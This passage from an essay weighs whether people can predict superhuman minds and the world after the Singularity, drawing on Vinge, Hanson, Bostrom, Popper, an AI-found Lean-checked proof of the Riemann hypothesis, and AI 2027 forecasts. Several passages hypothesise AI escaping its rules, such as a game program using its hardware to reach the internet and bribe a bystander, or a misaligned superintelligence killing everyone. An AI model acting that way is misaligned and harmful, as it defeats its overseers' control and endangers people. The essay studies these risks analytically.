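where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Two equal players can each expect 0.5. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and one of 800 points gives about 0.99. Somebody who has only just learned the rules can therefore forecast the result of an 800-point mismatch almost perfectly, with little idea of how the stronger player will win. The result also becomes easier to predict as the gap widens, which is the opposite of what the second premise would lead you to expect.

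The winner cannot be predicted with such confidence when the gap in ability is narrow. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in their 1997 match, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of slides on the history of computer chess. By the Elo formula, that is roughly the score expected from a 58-point rating lead, and a player with so small a lead often loses a short match. If two superhuman minds of equal ability had opposite aims, a human onlooker could predict neither the moves nor the winner.

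Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* extends the chess example to intelligent programs in general. As a program becomes more capable than the people watching it, they become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of where those actions will lead. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it play better than they could, but they still knew it would choose moves to win.

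The article uses a thought experiment to show that these are separate kinds of knowledge. In each position, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, then draws its move at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to do much better. If you know so little that you give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue moves completely at random, and a beginner could beat it.

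The meaning of a surprising move also depends on which player makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you can conclude that you are in more trouble than you had realised, because it rated that move best. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. Your probabilities for the next move leave out what you know about how Deep Blue chooses, and you need that knowledge to forecast the result. Someone who could work out every consequence of every move would not need to treat the two separately, but nobody can do that for chess.

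The second premise is therefore false as it stands. You may well have to be as capable as a mind to predict all of its actions unaided, but knowing what it wants, and that nothing is likely to stop it, can be enough to predict what it will achieve.

### Unknown goals and open rules

In chess, everyone knows the goal, and people rarely care how a player reaches it because the moves harm nobody. Outside chess, Yampolskiy points out, people may know a system's goal only in some vague form such as "make the world better". Even when they know it exactly, there are infinitely many ways to reach it, and he thinks most of them have harmful side effects. Suppose a very capable machine has the task of ending malaria. People might correctly predict that malaria will end but have no idea what else the machine will change in the process.

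People can sometimes learn about a mind whose goals they do not know. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. Engineers could guess that the pipes were metal to keep their shape and that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. They might recognise the machine as the work of an intelligence because almost any goal requires energy. If an agent's past actions have all led to results that fit one short description, observers might also guess that those results are its goal. But these guesses require a machine to inspect or past actions to study, and before the Singularity people have neither from smarter minds. Several goals may also fit the same past actions but lead to different actions later.

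Open rules create a different problem, because people may not know what the options are. A strong chess program's moves will often surprise a beginner, who can still be confident that it won't knock the board over. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligent program could only draw against them. But Yudkowsky points out that if the program could use its transistors as a radio transmitter, it might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The proof that perfect play leads to a draw covers only what happens on the grid, not what a player might do in the wider world.

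He also imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century. They would understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but they would not see the sketch as a solution because they would not know the facts that make an air conditioner work. He uses the term "strong uncontainability" for cases where an agent can win with options that others could not have invented and would not recognise as good even if they saw them.

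The example supports Vinge less than it first appears to. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, so they lacked only knowledge, and someone could have taught them the physics. Given electricity, they could also have switched the machine on and seen that it worked. And if they had known only that their descendants would be far more capable and would still dislike hot rooms, they could have predicted cooler houses, though they would not have predicted power stations.

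### Goldfish and people

Vinge compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. In the 1998 debate, Hanson objected that the comparison puts all minds on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that no mind can understand one much higher up. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express only a few kinds of claim and general systems, such as human thought, that can express almost any. Hanson noted that even some very stupid computer programs could take in almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail.

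He accepted that people might need new concepts to understand future minds properly, but saw no reason why someone couldn't explain those concepts to them. People had learned a great deal about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. He also thought that limits on what one person can grasp matter less than they seem to, because groups already manage systems that no member fully understands.

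The philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also supports his doubts about a single scale. A savant AI is superhuman at certain tasks and far below human ability at others. Schneider argues against the common assumption that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow skills through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. People might be unable to predict a savant system where it is strong but have little trouble where it is weak, so the second premise would need to specify the kind of thinking involved.

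Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email discussion, suggested that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly flies away from large animals, which helps it avoid people who might catch it. Finney concluded that people might correctly predict some simple things about superhumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had some reasons for his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but several depended on assumptions about such minds, especially that they would resemble networks of computers. He therefore kept that view only as an intuition and defended the milder claim that progress would become less knowable.

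He also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the conscious part may be quite small. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's but a vastly better unconscious one, much like a human with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". This idea helps people understand superhumans more than it helps them predict what superhumans will do. You may know a friend's character very well and still be unable to guess her next decision if she acts on information you do not have.

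On 7 September 1998, Hanson replied that he was mostly convinced Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He had little objection to Vinge's milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", and wanted to discuss how soon the change would come and how fast it would be. But in a later talk, which Brand summarises in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge still described the other side of the Singularity as unknowable.

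Hanson makes the stronger case in the exchange, arguing that people could in principle understand a superhuman. But even people who could follow any explanation would need someone to give them one, and it would have to be short enough for them to finish.

### A proof that nobody had read

In November 2026 mathematicians had to deal with a very long piece of reasoning by an AI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. This would give the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published a four-page note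 and 17 million lines of code for Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but no paper. He said that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the reasoning. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations, the definitions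 and intermediate results on which the theorems depend.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many at 100 pages a day would take nearly seven years. Torres also reports that Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years extracting the ideas. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and other AI models, but the 22 November version still relied on thirteen statements that it did not fully prove.

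These events show that predicting what a mind will do, understanding what it has done, and checking whether it is right are separate abilities. The word "unknowable" doesn't distinguish between them. Nobody could have predicted the steps of the proof without already having the proof. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point about all new knowledge, including human discoveries. The result was easier to guess, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Checking the proof took about a day, and by then people had barely begun to understand it.

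Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. The proof assistant Lean does something similar for proofs. It breaks the reasoning into steps small enough for a simple program to test, so the program can confirm that a proof is correct even if it could never have found the proof itself.

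The case gives some support to both Hanson and Vinge. Each step of the proof follows rules that people wrote and can understand, as Hanson would expect, but the whole was more than anyone could take in, which fits Vinge's milder claim. But the proof's original length exaggerated the difficulty. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, that also passed the checks. Claude's outpacing one expert on one proof also does not make it a superintelligence, so the case cannot show how well people would follow a mind that far exceeded them at nearly everything.

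A readable proof can still be wrong. Torres notes that a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human mathematician, appeared the day Alpöge released his. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the 940-page draft.

People could check Claude's work because they had agreed beforehand on exactly what it had to prove. To guard against cheating, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Few important questions allow this much control. If a superintelligence proposed a plan for reorganising a country's hospitals, officials could check its arithmetic and perhaps test parts of it in one city. But no formal statement defines a good health service, and officials might have to follow the plan for years before knowing whether it had worked.

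## What could still be known about the world afterwards

Even if people never understood a particular superhuman mind, they might still know something about the world such minds would bring about. In 1998, Bostrom called the claim that this world is unpredictable a very strong one, because it means that people cannot get knowledge of the world after the Singularity, not merely that they have little of it now. He wrote that anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the results of present actions.

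### Whether the claim defeats itself

Bostrom's objection shows that the claim is unwelcome, but not that it is false. If a ship has lost its rudder, the crew have no reason to argue about the course, but that doesn't mean the rudder is still there. To refute the claim, Bostrom would have to show separately that people do have reason to steer, most obviously by pointing to something they can foresee.

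The objection is stronger against people who accept the claim and also give advice, as Vinge did. In his 1998 replies, he wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" than the very fast one he expected. He most feared a fast transition during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. The race would come down to a few final hours in which both took very big risks, and he thought this might be a real extinction event. Like his 1993 advice about initial conditions, this ranking assumes some foresight, if only about whether people would survive.

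People who knew nothing about what would follow the Singularity could not compare different ways of entering it, but they could still compare entering it with waiting, because they know roughly what the present is like. Someone content with life might want to postpone it, and someone with an incurable disease might not.

Few forecasts are either certain or worthless. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who took part in the 1998 debate, pointed out that nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. In Nielsen's view, people can predict something about the future whenever they have reason to think some possibilities are more likely than others. Even a small difference in likelihood can matter. If one policy gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving and another gave it 51%, choosing the second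 would save 80 million more lives on average in a world of eight billion people.

### What physics rules out

Nielsen proposed starting with what a superintelligence could not do. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible for any mind. People can sometimes find limits like this without new physics. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s.

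Mathematics sets limits too. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge logic circuit from a compressed description of it. Computer scientists have proved that, however clever the programmer, the time an ordinary computer needs for the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length.

The limit on speed also restricts how long explosive growth can last. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 44 doublings more. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would therefore need the Sun's whole output after 44 years. To keep growing, it would have to reach other stars, and the region it could rech would expand no faster than light. The volume of a sphere whose radius grows at a constant speed is proportional to t³, where t is the time since expansion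 began, so its proportional growth rate is 3/t. After a thousand years of expansion, the supply of matter and energy could grow by only about 0.3% a year, however intelligent its owners were. This calculation assumes that matter is spread fairly evenly and that, as relativity holds, nothing can travel faster than light. It can't be used to predict what the owners would do with their supplies.

Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state, as long as they could measure success objectively. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. Nielsen admitted that such limits are arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

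Bostrom used physics more boldly, to predict that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation that spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half that speed, the wave would take about 52,000 years to reach the centre of our galaxy. But physics sets only the top speed, so Bostrom also had to assume that a superintelligence would want to expand. Vinge, for example, imagined that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commentators, made fun of such predictions by announcing several facts about the Singularity that he had settled by flipping a coin, including that a superintelligence would not expand in all directions at nearly the speed of light.

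Astronomers have seen no such wave, which is some evidence that civilisations that reach this stage are very rare or that most of them don't do what Bostrom expected. Vinge had suggested a third explanation, that such civilisations are too strange for people to interact with. In his 1998 replies, though, he wrote that the silence would make more sense if intelligent species tended to destroy themselves, which would make such civilisations rare.

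### Competition and selection

When many minds compete, a forecaster may not need to know their motives. Hanson thought the next century would probably bring a wider variety of minds, including people who had copied their minds into computers. Copied minds could multiply without waiting for children to grow up. Suppose two kinds start out equally numerous. One spends all its earnings on making copies and doubles every year, while the other keeps half its time for leisure and doubles every two years. After 20 years the first kind outnumbers the second by about a thousand to one, so someone who understood neither could still predict which would be common. Finney gave Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution as an example of the simple conclusions people might get right about superhumans.

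Bostrom agreed that economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable if there were several independent competitors, but he suspected there might not be. If a single superintelligence gained control of everything, it could keep its leisure without a competitor replacing it.

A different reply comes from a 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his comments in the debate. Bacteria exchange genes across a very wide range of types, so even the losers in a competition pass on some of what they have learned. Similarly, when a company fails, its staff take their knowledge elsewhere. Vinge imagined superhuman minds that merged and split in this way, with competition "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate." The two kinds of mind in the example above might combine before either had won, making it unclear what to count.

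Selection would still act on the pieces of knowledge that such minds exchanged, but the forecast would be less specific. Similarly, a doctor who starts using a new antibiotic can be fairly confident that bacteria somewhere will become resistant, but usually cannot tell which gene will make them so.

### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was to predict the world afterwards from the values of the people who build the first superintelligence. He reasoned that people will create such minds, or become them, and so should be able to influence those minds' values. A superintelligence would then have the technology to make the world conform to its values. Bostrom also expected it to keep the values it started with. He rejected the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and take up a worthier goal, because that tendency would be at most a law of human psychology.

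He called the result the track hypothesis. A forecaster lists the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an end state, in which the accessible universe contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. Once events are on the track to one of these states, they continue until they reach it. The forecaster may not know which track the world will take, but has only a fairly small number to consider. This is like forecasting the result of a chess game from knowing that the stronger player wants to win.

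The list stays short only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail, but he treated failure as a serious mistake and set it aside. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. But a mistake could produce a goal that nobody chose and no human being has ever held, so a list of people's values would not include it.

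In November 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI companies were not on track to align the automated researchers they might build in 2027. If the forecasters are right, knowing what the builders want will not help much in predicting what their machines will want.

Some predictions could still be right even if we were wrong about what a superintelligence wanted. Park benches and pleasure both require matter and energy, so a superintelligence that wanted to maximise either would have a reason to spread through space. Bostrom's colonisation wave is therefore a safer prediction than any of his end states, though it would be wrong if the superintelligence wanted to leave the rest of the universe alone.

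The track hypothesis also works best if one set of values wins completely. Two superintelligences with different values might divide the universe, compromise or fight, and the result might not be the end state that either would have reached alone. Forecasts based on competition require several independent agents, so a forecaster has to know how power will be distributed before choosing between the two methods.

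### From bounds to experience

Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew which value would win might not know what the world would look like. For example, it may be very hard to compute which physical arrangement of the universe would contain the most pleasure.

The same difficulty arises in a much smaller problem. Suppose you want the smallest square tray that will hold 11 square tiles, each 1 cm wide. The tray must be at least 3.32 cm wide, because its area has to be at least 11 square centimetres. It need not be wider than 4 cm, because the tiles fit into a tray of that size in rows. A well-known arrangement fits them into a tray about 3.88 cm wide, but it is irregular, with several tiles tilted at about 40 degrees. You would probably never guess this arrangement, even though you can work out the limits in a minute.

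Knowledge of the world after the Singularity could therefore be of several kinds, and each requires something different from the forecaster.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | No signal will travel faster than light | Correct physics and mathematics |
| Broad outcomes | Most matter within reach will serve one particular value | Knowledge of who will have power and what they will want |
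| Details | The physical form of a universe arranged for pleasure | The best means to the end, which may take a better mind to find |
| What life would feel like | The most intense pleasure any mind could have | Perhaps the experience itself |

Bostrom accepted Vinge's comparison with goldfish only for the last of these. People might have some abstract knowledge of a blissful future and still be unable to imagine living in it. He pointed out that they could still make useful predictions about how its inhabitants would think and behave.

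Vinge thought imagining such a life posed a deeper problem. In September 1998 he compared the change to an embryo of a few cells becoming a child. That change seems too great to describe as a widening of the embryo's view, even if someone might call the child an enhanced embryo. If future minds could copy and merge themselves, there might be no lasting person to whom the change happened. The question "What will it be like for us?" might then have no answer, rather than an answer nobody can know.

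Hanson expected foresight to fade gradually rather than stop at a particular date. He wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", and allowed that new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. If foresight stopped abruptly at 2045, forecasts for 2044 might be quite good and forecasts for 2046 worthless. If it faded gradually, the forecasts for 2046 would be only a little worse. Some subjects are also easier to forecast than others. A limit from physics should hold for a million years, whereas a forecast of next decade's politics may fail within months.

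### Planning for a century in a decade

People who now write about an intelligence explosion mostly proceed as if Hanson were right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that by the time AI contributed as much research effort as humans, AI's contribution would be growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by about 4% a year. If each contributed one unit at that point, a year later people would contribute 1.04 units and AI at least 25, so the total would be at least 13 times as large.

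MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People do not think any faster, so it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

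They predict the decisions people will face, such as who controls superintelligence, what rights digital minds should have and who owns resources in space. They expect these decisions to come quickly and to be hard to reverse. They also predict faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments take time. They do not try to predict most of the inventions, and their list of dangers explicitly includes technologies that nobody has yet anticipated.

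Not all of these problems can be left to later and wiser machines, because some of the dangers will arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence does, and some remedies are possible only beforehand. For example, while nobody knows who will come out ahead, that ignorance gives everyone a reason to sign an agreement to share power, as insurance against losing. The eventual winner may have no reason to sign.

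MacAskill and Moorhouse also list "value lock-in" among the challenges, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. The idea resembles Bostrom's tracks, which he used to make predictions, but they treat lock-in as something to prepare for. Their argument assumes that ideas such as rights and property will continue to matter, which is fairly safe for the first few years of an explosion but much less safe for the world that eventually follows.

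### How one forecast has done

The most detailed recent attempt to describe the transition is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. They called their project "an impossible task" and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war, but thought it was still worth attempting, just as military planners rehearse a war over Taiwan. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

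The scenario has two endings. In one, people slow down and reach a carefully managed future, and in the other, a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone. Both start from roughly the same premises, so even these forecasters did not claim to know the broad outcome.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had written an earlier forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as close to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own new scenario and found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year in the scenario was taking about 18 months in reality. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%.

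*MIT Technology Review* also assessed the forecast, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It found the scenario largely correct about AI companies' revenue, spending on data centres, and skill at coding and hacking, but less accurate about how society would react. The table combines results from both assessments.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
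| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Stock market in 2026 | Up 30% | Not up 30% |
| Protest against AI in Washington | 10,000 people | None of that size |

This pattern fits a fog better than a wall, but all the scored predictions are about the years before the Singularity, and Vinge never denied that people could foresee some of that period. Even if they all proved correct, that would not show that either ending is realistic.

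The forecasters have had more trouble with dates. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* shows that several of them moved their estimates for superhuman coding later during 2025, and early in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that before 2029 AI systems would be good enough at research for a company to prefer them, working alone, to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

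Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario. In even the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance. They now expect the automated researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and it relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic.

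Underestimates of this kind have been common. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Kokotajlo's group was also surprised by how fast things changed, but not by the kind of change, because they had already written a story in which AI speeds up AI research.

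## Why new knowledge cannot be foreseen

Someone who expects AI to speed up research may be able to estimate how fast discoveries will come, but not what they will be. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this kind of ignorance was enough to make the course of history unpredictable. His argument would still apply if nobody ever built a machine cleverer than a person.

### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can find the laws or trends of history and use them to predict its course. His main example was Marxism. *Can we predict the future course of history?* goes through the preface he wrote in 1957 for *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper says there that he had developed the book's main arguments by 1935, but that they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He believed he had since refuted it. The core of the refutation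 has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept the first step of his argument. The second step was decisive, and he found it convincing without a proof because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

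In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up Popper's argument and illustrated it with a conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, so the first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. He then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

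Popper's argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. Other kinds of social prediction are still possible. Economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

### A machine that predicts itself

Popper also believed he could prove the second step formally. He claimed that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The proof is in *The Open Universe* (1982). *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* notes that Popper credited the technique to Alan Turing, who had told him about it around 1950.

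Popper argued that a machine trying to predict its own state an hour ahead could not finish before the hour was up, because it would have to account for all the calculating it would do in that hour, including the work on the prediction itself.

The physicist David Wolpert later proved a more general result, which Scientific American compares to the liar's paradox. Suppose you ask a machine, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. More computing power would not help as long as the machine is part of the universe it is meant to predict.

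These proofs rule out perfect self-prediction, but Popper's argument needed more than that. A machine that fails on the trick question might still forecast next year's wheat harvest very well. Similarly, a computer's operators cannot know the billionth digit of pi before it has been calculated, but they can estimate how long the calculation will take.

The proofs are also consistent with one mind predicting another's discoveries. A chemistry teacher usually knows what her pupils will find out in tomorrow's lesson. Humanity as a whole has never had such a teacher, but after the Singularity machines could fill that role if they already knew what human researchers were about to discover. But if Popper was right, even a superintelligence could not know today what it would find out only tomorrow, so it too would face a future it could not fully foresee.

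### How much of a discovery can come early

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it yet, so of course nobody has it yet. The article compares him to a professor who warns a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reasoning is correct, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't show that people will ever learn anything unexpected.

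People will almost certainly keep making unexpected discoveries, as Mises Wire accepts, because they always have. But that is a conclusion from experience, and Popper had promised a refutation "for strictly logical reasons". The objection therefore defeats his argument as pure logic but matters little to a forecaster, who would be foolish to expect a century without surprises.

The more important question is how much people can know about a discovery before anyone makes it. The wheel suits MacIntyre's argument because anyone who can describe a wheel has mostly invented it. But at the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted what television would do without any idea how to build a set.

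Sometimes people already have an invention but don't yet know that it works. Moderna and its partners settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. They then spent most of the year finding out whether it protected people.

MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have correctly predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. But a sledge or a tame ox would have fulfilled that prediction as well as a wheel, so it would not have given his listener a reason to start building roads. A forecaster can often avoid Popper's difficulty by being vague, but a vague forecast is less useful to anyone who has to prepare.

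### Atomic energy

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes a war in the 1950s in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities. In the story, a scientist learns in 1933 how to release the energy of atoms. Wells took the science from the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had explained that radium gives off an enormous amount of energy, but over thousands of years, and nobody knew how to make it come out faster.

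On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so. Physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, and because nearly all the particles missed, the process used far more energy than it released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had read Wells's novel the year before, saw a report of the speech in *The Times*. That month he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel them. If a neutron split an atom and released two more neutrons, and each of those split another atom, the number of neutrons would double at every step. After about 80 steps, the reaction would have split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

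Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, or whether any would. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945.

Wells therefore predicted atomic bombs 31 years early, although his worked quite differently from real ones and went on exploding for weeks. Rutherford understood atoms far better than Wells did and was right about every method he knew. He was wrong because he didn't know of the method that worked. MacIntyre's point about the wheel doesn't apply to Szilard, because he could describe a chain reaction five years before anyone knew of a material that might sustain one.

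Wells's forecast is a problem for Popper only if it counts as knowledge. The second step of Popper's argument is about prediction by rational or scientific methods, and Wells did start from real science. But in 1914 his readers had no reliable way to tell his atomic bombs from the inventions in other novels that were never built.

### The economists who missed the Industrial Revolution

The classical economists had an easier task than Wells, who had to imagine a particular invention. They needed only to foresee that inventions would keep coming, and they lived in Britain as the Industrial Revolution began. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work, yet he thought a country would eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed, and could then advance no further.

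David Ricardo explained in 1817 why growth should eventually stop. Suppose a farm worker's wage is 5 sacks of grain and the best land yields 10 sacks per worker, which leaves the farmer a profit of 5. As the population grows, farmers have to plough poorer land that yields only 6 sacks, for a profit of 1. They compete for the better land until its rent rises to 4 sacks, so profit there falls to 1 as well. Once the poorest land in use yields only 5 sacks, profits are zero and nobody has a reason to invest.

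Ricardo knew that better machines and farming methods interrupted this decline, but he treated them as only delaying it. Output per person in Britain is now more than ten times what it was when he wrote.

His mistake was reasonable. The theory fitted most earlier history, and economic historians now think that British output per person grew by well under 1% a year in the early decades of industry. At 0.4% a year, it would have risen by about 13% in thirty years, and a run of bad harvests could easily have hidden the increase. So it can be hard to foresee even that discoveries will continue, let alone what they will be.

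Popper thought that historicists' central mistake was to treat trends as laws. Forecasters today can still make this mistake, even though they have two centuries of growth to extrapolate that Ricardo did not have. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses the distinction between trends and laws against longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a moral priority. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravity will still hold. Forecasts of superintelligence rely on trends that can stop, such as the growing number of transistors on a chip.

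The essay gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction, where AGI means artificial general intelligence. Few people would choose that example now that some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a few years. The essay quotes a reply from Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that forecasts about climate and about AI differ only in degree. He has a point, because a climate forecast for 2100 depends on physics and also on how much fuel people will burn, and therefore partly on what they will invent.

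A trend can also be a fairly good guide for decades. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) includes a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was within 3%. That percentage slightly overstates its accuracy, because most of the carbon dioxide was already there in 1972, and the forecast overestimated the increase by about a quarter.

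### What studies of old forecasts have found

Measuring how often forecasters are right requires checking many forecasts. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate a hundred forecasts from 1967. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed them in *The Year 2000* as innovations that were "very likely" before the end of the century. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs and growing power were already clear trends in 1967.

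Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a better result. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them judging each forecast. A technology counted as achieved if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, offered it for sale or had put it to use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

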